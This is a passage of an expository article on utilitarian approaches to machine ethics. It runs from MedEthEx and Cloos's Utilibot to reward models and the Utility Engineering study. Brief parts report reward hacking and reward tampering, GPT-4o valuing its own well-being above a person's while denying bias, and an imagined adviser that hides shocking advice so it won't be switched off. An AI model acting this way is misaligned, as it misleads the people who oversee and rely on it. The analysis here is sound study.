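The case against weights depends on the numerical codes, as Jeremy's choice of prize did. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 1.1 for preventing harm, 0.6 for doing good and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the learned principle in all 18 cases. A weighted sum can therefore represent these judgements about patients if full autonomy counts enough to outweigh even the patient's death.

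The new method guarantees agreement with intuition in the training cases, because the answers there are themselves intuitions. Anderson and colleagues took them from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team. Where experts disagree, the program has no answers to learn from. Wallach thought it "quite a lovely, little logical system" in a very confined ethical universe.

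In a later interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson granted that utilitarians might regard net good as the only ethically relevant feature of an act, but argued that finer distinctions may still be needed to show the reasoning behind a decision. MedEthEx can show that reasoning better than Jeremy. Someone who disagrees with a score of 1.6 from Jeremy can only propose another number, while a doctor who disagrees with MedEthEx can say which part of its principle is wrong.

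### The utilitarian reply

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends hedonistic act utilitarianism against the Andersons, who had praised Ross's theory for allowing "needed exceptions" to absolute principles. The paper argues that this praise may beg the question, because an ethical theory has to work out whether the exceptions people make in everyday life are justified.

The reply uses the philosopher R. M. Hare's version of the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure to explain why intuitions are often reliable. People should normally follow rules of thumb, such as respecting patients' refusals, and calculate only when they have full information and plenty of time. On this view, the intuition against killing one person to save five comes from a rule that does good in nearly every real case, and an imaginary case in which killing would do more good is no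 evidence against the theory.

This is a fair answer to the fourth criterion. A theory on which some expert intuitions are mistaken will fail any test that treats those intuitions as correct. Some non-utilitarians make the same complaint. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, derive duties from the conditions for having coherent reasons, partly to avoid dealing with conflicting intuitions. But according to the reply itself, ethical theory has to begin with considered moral judgements, for where else could one begin? Both sides therefore rely on intuitions, but disagree about how many a theory may eventually overturn.

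Another part of the reply is that any programmed ethics has to assign numbers to values, so the difficulty is not peculiar to utilitarianism. MedEthEx uses scores from −2 to +2, and patients asked to rate their pain from 1 to 10 can usually give a number or a range. These points are correct, but MedEthEx relies on weaker assumptions about its numbers, because its rule only checks whether differences between scores reach certain thresholds, whereas Jeremy multiplies its scores and adds them across people.

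The theory offered in the reply is also not quite the one Jeremy implements, because it is a satisficing version that accepts any act that is good enough. At one point in the reply, an act counts as good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. This standard would rule out killing one person to save five, but it would also rule out most hard choices. It doesn't fit the reply's own example of a doctor who leaves Paul in tolerable pain so that Peter can have the medicine he needs to survive.

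The reply gives the example of an imaginary medical adviser called HedonMed, which would calculate everyone's welfare and fall back on rules of thumb when it ran out of time or information. It would count a patient's sense of being in control as part of their welfare, and override their autonomy only rarely. It would also withhold any recommendation so shocking that its users would switch it off. Doctors would then not know whether HedonMed's advice was the result of its calculation or the most they could be expected to accept.

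HedonMed would need complete information about its patients' physical and psychological states. The reply admits that the necessary technology does not exist and recommends giving machines the rules of thumb until it does.

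## Robots designed to predict and weigh consequences, from 2000

Jeremy's users had to predict every consequence themselves, but a robot that acts alone has to make its own predictions. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser objected that utilitarianism requires too many predictions. Cloos (2005) paraphrased their objection in *The Utilibot Project* as the claim that it is impossible to calculate all the consequences of all actions, for everyone affected, for all time.

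The number of possible paths grows quickly even in a small problem. Suppose a robot has ten possible acts and each can turn out in five ways, which makes 50 paths. A second choice like this makes 2,500, and five choices in a row make 312.5 million. A computer that evaluates a million paths per second would need about five minutes for five choices and about 3,100 years for ten. The robot also has to assign each path a value for every person it affects.

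Cloos replied that the objection treats utilitarianism as a decision procedure, when most utilitarians regard it as a criterion of rightness. A designer can therefore choose a different procedure, but the robot still needs one. Cloos chose maximizing expected utility, which requires much of the same calculation. He made the calculation more manageable by starting with one person in one home and a short list of dangers.

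### The Utilibot

Cloos designed the Utilibot to mop floors, make tea, clean the kitchen worktop and respond to medical emergencies. His paper is a sketch and does not report a working robot. The Wellnet, which makes the robot's ethical decisions, has four modules.

The User Network estimates the user's health. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and each variable has a table listing the probability of each of its values given its causes. The network is "dynamic", meaning it repeats the diagram for successive moments and can project how the user's health will change. Its evidence comes from a medical questionnaire, the robot's own questions and a wearable sensor that transmits the user's heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen.

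Suppose Omar has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stroke today, and his sensor gives a warning on 90% of days with a stroke and 1% of days without one. A warning then raises the probability of a stroke to about 0.9%. Cloos cites a fourfold risk for people with high blood pressure, so if Omar has high blood pressure, the same warning raises the probability to about 3.5%.

In an emergency, the robot would call an ambulance, transmit the user's vital signs and give oxygen and an aspirin. Cloos called these actions non-threatening, but some strokes come from bleeding in the brain, which aspirin can make worse. A network with no variable for the type of stroke cannot predict that harm, even if its other probabilities are accurate.

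The Environment Network does the same for hazards in the home, such as wet floors, carbon monoxide, medicines and cleaning products. It stores figures such as the probability of a fall on a wet floor, and marks the hazards on a map of the house.

The Decision Network combines this information with the robot's possible acts and gives each outcome a utility, from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for optimal vital signs. In Cloos's example, a temperature of 108 °F (42 °C) or more is fatal and scores −1,000, while a high fever of 104 °F (40 °C) may score −800. A multi-attribute function, like those decision analysts use, scores combinations of symptoms.

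Cloos thought the scale was not arbitrary because the best value for each vital sign is a fact about the species. This helps to set the ends of the scale but not the points between them. A straight line from +1,000 at a normal 98.6 °F to −1,000 at 108 °F would give the fever about −150. Suppose a drug will either return Omar's temperature to normal or kill him. If the fever scores −800, giving him the drug has the higher expected utility whenever its chance of killing him is below 90%. With the straight line, the limit is about 57%. No doctor would accept either risk. A planner that predicted Omar's recovery without the drug would allow less risk, but the scale would still put a high fever very close to death.

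Vital signs also take the place of pleasure in Utilibot 1.0. A false alarm hardly affects Omar's blood pressure, so on this scale alone the robot should call an ambulance at the slightest chance of a stroke, even if repeated false alarms ruin his evenings. Cloos left pleasure and pain to a second version, which would use Kahneman's experienced utility, and a third version would add a second person. Utilibot 1.0 therefore doesn't have to measure feelings or compare one person's with another's.

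### Planning several steps ahead

The last module, the Wellnet Planner, deals with acts whose value depends on what the robot does later. It treats the problem as a Markov decision process, which has:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- the acts available in each state
- the probability T(s, a, s′) that act a in state s leads to state s′
- rewards, which may be negative

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and act, and not on how the robot got there. A solution is a policy, which assigns an act to every state. Cloos attached rewards to states, but the example below is shorter if they can also depend on acts. The value of a state under the best policy is then

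V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)]

where the sum covers every state s′ that might come next.

Suppose Omar's kitchen floor is dirty. Mopping it is worth 10, but if he is at home there is a 2% chance of a fall that costs 600, so mopping then is worth 10 − 12 = −2. Each hour of waiting costs 1, and there is a 50% chance that he will go out by the end of the hour and stay out until a mopped floor would be dry. Cloos's planner would use an algorithm called policy iteration:

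1. Start with any policy, such as always mopping at once. This is worth −2 if Omar is at home and 10 if he is out.
2. Look for a better act in each state. With Omar at home, waiting an hour and then following the current policy is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3. This beats −2, so the new policy is to wait while he is at home.
3. Evaluate the new policy. With Omar at home, its value satisfies V = −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V, so V = 8.
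4. Repeat until no change improves the policy. Here none does, so the robot should wait for Omar to go out.

This way of planning partly answers the intractability objection. A search through the tree of 312.5 million paths evaluates two paths separately even if they lead to the same situation, but a Markov decision process merges them. With 1,000 states, ten acts and five outcomes per act, planning five steps ahead takes 250,000 evaluations (1,000 × 50 × 5).

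The saving depends on keeping the number of states small. Each yes-or-no fact in the description of the world doubles that number, so 30 such facts give more than a billion states. But the robot cannot take account of facts that are left out. In one of Cloos's examples, the robot sprays cleaning fluid on a worktop where there may be food, and it can avoid poisoning someone only if its states record whether food is there.

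Designers must also choose the rewards. If each hour with a dirty floor subtracted 7 instead of 1, waiting for Omar to go out would have a value of −4, and the robot should mop at once. Cloos suggested that the rewards settle conflicts such as speed against safety. They determine what the robot does, but only because a designer has already decided how much a clean floor matters compared with a broken hip.

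### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a simpler idea on small wheeled robots. Their "consequence engine" is a simulator that runs alongside a robot's ordinary controller. Every half-second, it simulates about 30 possible actions, each ten seconds ahead, and predicts the consequences for the robot and others nearby.

To explain how the robot uses these predictions, they imagined a robot and a person both heading for a hole. The danger scores run from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and the last column gives their total.

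| Robot's act | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Turn right and collide with the person | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Winfield and his co-authors used a rule instead of the sum. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an act that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the act that is least dangerous for the person, which here is the collision. Choosing by the sum would give the same result here, but if a collision scored 6 for each of them, it would mean letting the person fall, while the rule would still lead to the collision. A hedonist can accept the rule, because damage to a robot that feels nothing matters only through its effects on people.

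The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the paper and concluded that the robot implements a consequentialist ethics in a limited sense. In her view, quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), it can attend to one kind of moral consideration. This is a weaker claim than saying it can choose the right act all things considered.

The experiments took place in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot had the consequence engine. The others, which stood in for people, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. When the robot with the engine was alone, it always avoided the hole on the way to its goal. When one other robot was present, the robot with the engine always left its route and cut in front of the other, making it swerve to safety.

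The researchers then ran 33 trials in which they sent two robots towards the hole at once. The rescuer saved both in 3 trials, one in 16 and neither in 14, although it had enough time to save at least one. Winfield (2014) explained in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the rescuer "dithers", starting towards one robot, then detecting the danger to the other and turning round. The team had decided not to program a rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought this was a job for ethicists.

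Almost any rule would have done better, including tossing a coin and sticking to the result. The robot dithered because its engine predicted the other robots' movements without allowing for its own robot's next decision. The engine simulated each act as if the robot would continue with it, although the robot could choose another half a second later. A Markov decision process allows for later decisions, so once the rescuer had moved a little closer to one robot, completing that rescue would have had the higher value.

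*There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2010) discusses a scene in the film *I, Robot* in which a robot saves a man with a 45% chance of survival instead of a girl with an 11% chance. A utilitarian robot should try to save the girl only if her survival would add more than four times as much happiness as his. The man thinks a human being would have known to save her. Grau interprets this as an objection to calculating at all, and argues that such objections have less force against a machine, which need not have loved ones or projects of its own to set aside.

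Winfield's robots also had a lot of help with prediction. A tracking system in the room located every robot, the simulations ran on a laptop, and the researchers had programmed the arena into the simulator. The ten-second limit on prediction mattered little in an arena with one danger. On a street, a robot with the same limit would classify a rescue as successful even if pushing someone clear of a hole put them in the path of a car 11 seconds later.

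### How many researchers built and tested

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other case, by Anderson and Anderson, in which researchers had given real robots moral principles. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), whose survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* also included software and detailed designs, found 49 papers describing 48 machines. They classed nine of the papers as consequentialist, including those on Jeremy, the Utilibot and the consequence engine, and fifteen as deontological (based on duties or rules).

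More than half of the papers reported no evaluation of the system or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Tolmeijer and her co-authors could hardly compare the machines because the field had no benchmarks and no agreement on the correct output. Only 27% of the machines processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person first had to turn the situation into numbers or symbols, as Jeremy's users did.

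Three of the nine consequentialist papers had no evaluation, including those on Jeremy and the Utilibot. Winfield's robots were easier to test because the researchers could count how many fell into the hole. Testing whether a household robot makes its owner happier would be as hard as testing Jeremy's advice.

In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and found that researchers discussed utilitarianism much more than principles such as doing no harm. They suggested that this may be because utilitarianism is well known.

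### Settling for good enough

A machine has less to calculate if it doesn't have to find the best act. The satisficing theory in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, by Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas, requires only a good enough act, and the choice takes into account the effort of gathering information and calculating.

Suppose a medical robot has found an act with a value of 50, and another minute of searching would raise that value by 5 on average. If a minute's delay harms the patient by 8, the robot should stop searching and act. A utilitarian can agree, because stopping early here produces more expected good than looking for the best act.

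The robot has to estimate how much it would gain by searching, which also takes time. At some point, its designers have to set a rule that it follows without further calculation. To set that rule, they need to know roughly how good the available acts are. A robot that accepts any act worth at least 50 may stop at one far worse than the best if the best is worth 500, and will never find an acceptable act if the best is worth 40.

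### Too many plans

Computer scientists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. They usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n², and intractable if it grows faster than any such power, as 2ⁿ does. In 2005, Reynolds published an early analysis of ethical actions in these terms. Stenseke's *On the computational complexity of ethics* (2024) is a much longer one.

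Stenseke first sets the prediction problem aside by imagining an oracle that instantly gives the value of any act or plan. A machine then needs only n queries to find the best of n acts. But acts can interact. Ruth might enjoy a bottle of wine or a drive to the coast, but she shouldn't combine them. To be sure of finding the best combination, the machine has to query all 2ⁿ − 1 of them. If the order also matters, there are 64 plans for four acts, about 9.9 million for ten and about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. At a billion queries per second, checking every plan for twenty acts would take about 210 years.

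Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He also finds intractable problems for machines that follow duties or learn virtues, so his results give little reason to abandon utilitarianism for another theory. The results concern methods guaranteed to find the best answer in every case, including the worst. He accepts that small problems cause no trouble in practice, and many larger problems have a structure that makes them easier to solve. If the values of acts add up, for example, the machine can choose every act with a positive value and needs only n questions.

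A robot can also avoid the difficulty by estimating the value of an act from a sample of its possible futures. If it has ten acts to choose from and will follow a fixed policy afterwards, it can simulate 10,000 random futures for each act and average their values. If these values have a standard deviation of 50, the typical error in each average is 0.5. The error is the same whether there are a million possible futures or 10¹⁷.

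Sampling is reliable only if the simulator gives the right probabilities and no rare outcome matters too much. A disaster with a probability of one in a million and a value of −10 million lowers an act's expected value by 10, but a sample of 10,000 futures has a 99% chance of missing it.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Sampling and merging reduce the amount of calculation, but Stenseke's oracle does not exist, and more computing power cannot supply facts that nobody has. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that the foreseeable effects of an act are a tiny part of its total effects. In one of his examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. Such cases count against Moore's hope that the effects of an act fade with time.

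The usual reply, as with Moore, is that the unknown effects of each choice have the same expected value and cancel out. This reply works only if the expected values are almost exactly equal. Suppose Ruth and Omar can go to the beach or the cinema, and the remote effects of either choice are worth plus or minus one million. If the chance of a good result is 50% for the beach and 50.0001% for the cinema, the cinema gains 2 units of expected value, which is more than the beach's lead of 0.8. Lenman denied that having no evidence either way justifies assuming that the probabilities are equal.

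Hilary Greaves answered Lenman in *Cluelessness* (2016). She thought it reasonable to assign equal probabilities in cases such as helping someone across a road, where nothing suggests that either choice has better remote effects. She found the problem harder when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving money to a charity that saves children's lives may change the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Different reasonable probabilities then support different decisions, and calculating more precisely from one set of probabilities doesn't show that the set is right.

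Engineers often avoid the distant future by stopping the calculation at a fixed horizon, as Winfield's robots did, or by discounting later rewards. Suppose the reward at each step lies between −1,000 and +1,000 and counts for 10% less than the same reward one step earlier. Everything after the first hundred steps can then change the total by at most 0.27, so a planner can safely ignore it. But this guarantee comes entirely from the discount rate and the limits on the rewards. A hedonist who values pleasure equally whenever it comes could justify the 10% only as an estimate of how quickly an act's effects die out, and Moore could not prove that they do.

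It is sensible to assume that the remote effects of mopping a floor are balanced, since nobody has reason to think that mopping at ten or at eleven is better for later generations. The assumption is much riskier for a machine that advises on population policy. Better forecasting, including by AI systems, can help with the next few years, because people can compare the forecasts with what happens. If the machine's designers stop its calculation after fifty years, they are betting that later effects will not reverse its advice.

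## Utility functions learned from human comparisons, up to 2026

The Andersons and Cloos wrote their programs' utility scales by hand and could give little reason for the numbers they chose. Most designers now fit the numbers to people's choices instead. They show people pairs of things, ask which is better, and use a computer to find the scores that best reproduce the answers. The method began in the psychology of perception about a century ago.

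### Scores from inconsistent choices

Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement in 1927. He assumed that the same thing strikes a person differently on different occasions. Each time Ruth tastes a wine, her impression is a random draw from a bell curve around some average, and she prefers wine A to wine B whenever A's draw is higher. If the draws are independent, then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

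Here μ is the average impression a wine makes, σ is the spread of those impressions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If Ruth picks A 70% of the time, the averages are 0.52 units apart, where a unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, one of each wine. Thurstone also used the method on moral opinions. He asked 266 students in Chicago which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 19, and turned their answers into a scale.

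In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model that is easier to compute. It uses the logistic function in place of the bell curve:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the scores of A and B. Turning this round gives a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)), so a 70% preference means a difference of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If Ruth also prefers B to a third wine, C, 70% of the time, A is 1.69 above C, and she should pick A over C about 84% of the time. If she picks C half the time, no three scores will fit her choices.

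The zero of this scale is arbitrary because only differences enter the formula. Adding 100 to every wine's score changes no prediction.

The unit of utility depends on how inconsistently the rater chooses. Suppose Omar picks A over B 90% of the time. His difference is 2.20, about 2.6 times Ruth's, but he may enjoy A no more than she does and just pay closer attention when he tastes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) makes this explicit by dividing the difference by a noise scale, β. A difference of 0.85 with β at 1 leads to the same choices as a difference of 8.5 with β at 10, so choices alone can't show whether a rater has a strong preference or just chooses with little noise. Edgeworth's unit, the just noticeable difference, had the same weakness.

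Unanimous choices are a worse guide to strength of preference. Nearly everyone prefers a biscuit to nothing, and nothing to a broken leg. If both preferences hold 100% of the time, both estimated utility differences are infinite. Statisticians usually add a penalty for large scores, which keeps the differences finite but would make these two equal if there were no other data. Comparisons with many intermediate options would make the two estimates differ, but only by counting how many steps people can reliably distinguish.

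### Reward models

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs. It is usually a neural network that takes a question and an answer as input and produces one number. Developers typically fit and use it like this:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A human rater marks the better one.
3. The reward model scores both, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a predicted probability. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the first answer has a 69% chance of winning.
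4. The computer calculates a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the answer the rater chose. Here it is 0.37 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.17 if the rater chose the second.
5. It adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over many thousands of pairs.
6. It then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

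The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thurstone's scale covered only the 19 crimes on his list, whereas a reward model also scores answers that no one has rated. This makes it useful for training, but nobody has checked most of its scores.

Raters choose the better answer according to their instructions or tastes, so the score is closer to decision utility, which is inferred from choices, than to experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels. For example, an answer that tells a user an unwelcome truth about his pension may score well and still upset him.

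### Pooling people who disagree

Developers normally fit one score to comparisons from many raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents when the choices depend on "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the choices but that the reward model can't observe, such as the rater's identity.

Their example is a chatbot for American college applicants. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students, but 80% of its users have high incomes. Suppose the information slightly annoys those users and helps the others a great deal:

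| Users | Share | Utility of including it | Utility of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | −1 | 0 |
| Low income | 20% | +20 | 0 |
| Average | | +3.2 | 0 |

Including the information has the higher average utility. But 80% of the comparisons favour omitting it, so the fitted score for omitting it is higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If the grant were worth 2,000 to each low-income student instead of 20, neither the comparisons nor the fit would change.

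Scores fitted to human comparisons do not always follow the majority's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating each of the others. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 10, B at 2 and C at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1. If raters always choose the answer they value more, B ranks first with a Borda count of 0.7, against 0.6 for A, even though 60% of raters prefer A.

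| Answer | Average utility | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 2.0 | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 0.4 | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A has the highest average utility and wins a majority against each rival, yet B gets the highest fitted score. Without C in the data, A would come first. The 60% could also move A into first place by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the method have a reason to misreport this way.

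The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utilities with percentile ranks among the available options and then averages the ranks. Harsanyi's theorem left open how much weight each person's utility should get, and this procedure sets the weights by a convention that few developers consciously chose. Because nobody's rank can exceed 100%, the procedure has the advantage that a few people with extreme preferences can't dominate the result, but the same cap applies to a low-income student who badly needs a grant.

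Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context don't always contain enough information to recover even the order of the average utilities, so no better fit to the same data can solve the problem in general. The original fit does get the order right under some conditions, such as when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same bell curve for every option.

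"Distributional Preference Learning" (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) fits a range of possible scores to each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. The method was tested on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Using average scores, one version of the model scored the harmful answer higher for 32% of prompts designed to elicit one. Using the low end of each answer's range reduced this to 13%. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't reveal how much an answer matters to the people who need it, such as information about a grant to students who need financial aid.

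### Optimising a learned score

A reward model is most reliable for answers like the ones its raters saw. A computer that searches hard for high scores tends to find answers that the model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected answers using the small models, and checked how the large one scored them. In one method, best-of-n sampling, the computer writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As n increased, the true score rose at first and then declined,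 even though the small model's score kept rising. The true gain followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers depart from the system's usual ones. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the computer picks from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, it is down to 1.16.

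Chance explains part of this. If half the variation in scores is random error, about half the apparent gain from picking the top answer is luck. But simple random error would only slow the rise of the true score and, as Gao and colleagues note, wouldn't make it fall. The fall must have another cause, perhaps errors that are larger for unusual answers.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline in models trained this way, with GPT-4 as judge.

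Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. For a simplified problem, they showed that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever limit is lower restricts the gain, so a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising early. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model in place of people. The best true gain closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest model a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that more data helps very slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain possible with a thousand comparisons would require a trillion.

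All three studies measured how far a learned score departs from the judge that supplied or checked it, without measuring how well that judge's choices reflect anyone's happiness.

### Ranking scenarios by pleasantness

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied the same kind of fit to pleasantness, which is closer to what Bentham wanted to measure. Their paper *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* introduced the ETHICS dataset, which includes a utilitarianism task. Contributors wrote short first-person scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. For example, "I got a seat on the train" should rank above "I got a seat on the train, and it was wet". A network learned to score each scenario and was tested on whether its scores ranked new pairs in the same order as people had.

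Guessing would get 50% right. The best model in 2020 got about 82% on the ordinary test and 67% on a harder one, from which the researchers had removed many easy examples. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its prompt, got about 74% and 65%. Current models almost certainly do better, but their developers rarely report results on this task, so a comparable score for 2026 is hard to find.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can order pairs of scenarios on which people largely agree. The task doesn't test whether the model can tell if one scenario is three times as pleasant as another, or if one person's dry seat is worth more than another's.

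### Utilities fitted to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to the language models themselves. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, with the options in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's model to the percentage of answers for each option.

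They did this with 23 models. The more capable models made more consistent choices, and the utility they assigned to a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose x over y, y over z and z over x. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

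Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense". The results show that the answers are orderly, but not what produces the order. A system that has learned from human writing which events people welcome would also rank a kayak above an asteroid every time.

Their most widely discussed results were exchange rates between lives. For each group of people, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N of its members:

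U(N) = a × ln N + b

If two groups have the same a, one life in the group with the higher b is worth e^(Δb/a) lives in the other, where Δb is the difference between their b values. With a = 0.5 and Δb = 1.15, the rate is about 10 to 1. GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, that one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives, and that the model's own well-being ranked above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny that it favours any country's people.

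### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted pages of software code before the question. The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated throughout.

A high correlation across very different outcomes can hide large changes in exchange rates. In the example above, reducing the difference between the two groups from 1.15 to 0.70 would barely alter a ranking that runs from kayaks to asteroids, but it would lower the rate from 10 to about 4, because the rate depends exponentially on the difference.

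Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found changes of about this size. They put the choices inside ordinary tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and compared five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but rankings within a subject changed considerably, and exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Changing the task made far more difference than rephrasing the prompt. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which examined how much money models would accept for a user's inconvenience, found that changing the language of the prompt could raise the sum by up to two orders of magnitude.

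Requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" also affects the results. If the model has no settled tendency to favour either group, some small habit will still decide its answer, and that habit will appear in the fitted utilities as a difference in the value of lives. When researchers let GPT-4o choose a neutral option, it consistently treated lives as equal regardless of nationality. A critic who reran the original experiment with a reworded question also found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raised a similar doubt about survey-style tests of models' cultural values, which often omit such systematic checks.

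Mazeika replied to critics that a reworded question can describe a different state of the world, so they shouldn't expect identical utilities. That is fair, but he also accepted that the models have no single utility function. A commenter in the online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* pointed out that Mazeika had reported exchange rates much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. The commenter concluded that the whole effect disappears, but that goes too far, since Trhlik and colleagues let their models reason first and still found that the rates depended on the task.

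A model's stated preferences may also have little connection with what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether outcomes with high fitted utility act as incentives for better work. Judges compared the resulting work without knowing which outcome went with it. The main result was null, although the paired outcomes differed by an average of 2.18 units of utility. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a separate study by Yamin and colleagues examined models' choices in practice and found only moderate coherence.

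Claims that a model is "utilitarian" need the same caution. An earlier study suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than its other models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test with the same prompt on GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, and got utilitarian answers 99% of the time.

The evidence therefore supports little more than a fairly stable rough ranking. Adding up gains and losses also requires exchange rates, which are the least stable part.

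### Roff's argument about reinforcement learning

Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that a moral theory enters machine learning before anyone chooses what to reward. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Like the Utilibot's planner, it uses rewards, values and a policy. Roff matches the reward to pleasure and pain, the value to the good that a utilitarian maximises, and the policy to a decision procedure. She concludes that the method implicitly introduces "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism".

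If she is right, some well-known engineering failures are new versions of old philosophical objections. The cleaning robot that collects the same dust twice earns reward in a way its designer didn't want, much as a person who gets all their pleasure from a trivial game meets a simple hedonist's standard. A system that tampers with its own reward input resembles someone who enters Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any pleasant experience a person wants.

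Roff anticipates the objection that such a system is "utilitarian" in a different sense from the philosophers'. She answers that the technical sense expresses the logic of the philosophical one in mathematical form.

A reward is a training signal, not a theory of the good. A designer can use the same algorithm to reward a chess program for winning, even if that pleases nobody, or to reward an assistant for keeping promises whatever the consequences. Like hedonistic act utilitarianism, the algorithm maximises something, but it doesn't require that only pleasure and pain matter or that everyone's count equally. Roff herself notes that utilitarianism is not egoism and that a reinforcement learner isn't social by nature, so a system that maximises its own reward is, if anything, closer to an egoist. Even a reward model fitted to thousands of people's rankings averages those rankings, not the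 people's pleasures.

A language model also usually receives no reward after training. Training has changed the network, but it doesn't follow that the network now pursues reward. Mazeika and colleagues likewise warn against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values, though they think such values exist.

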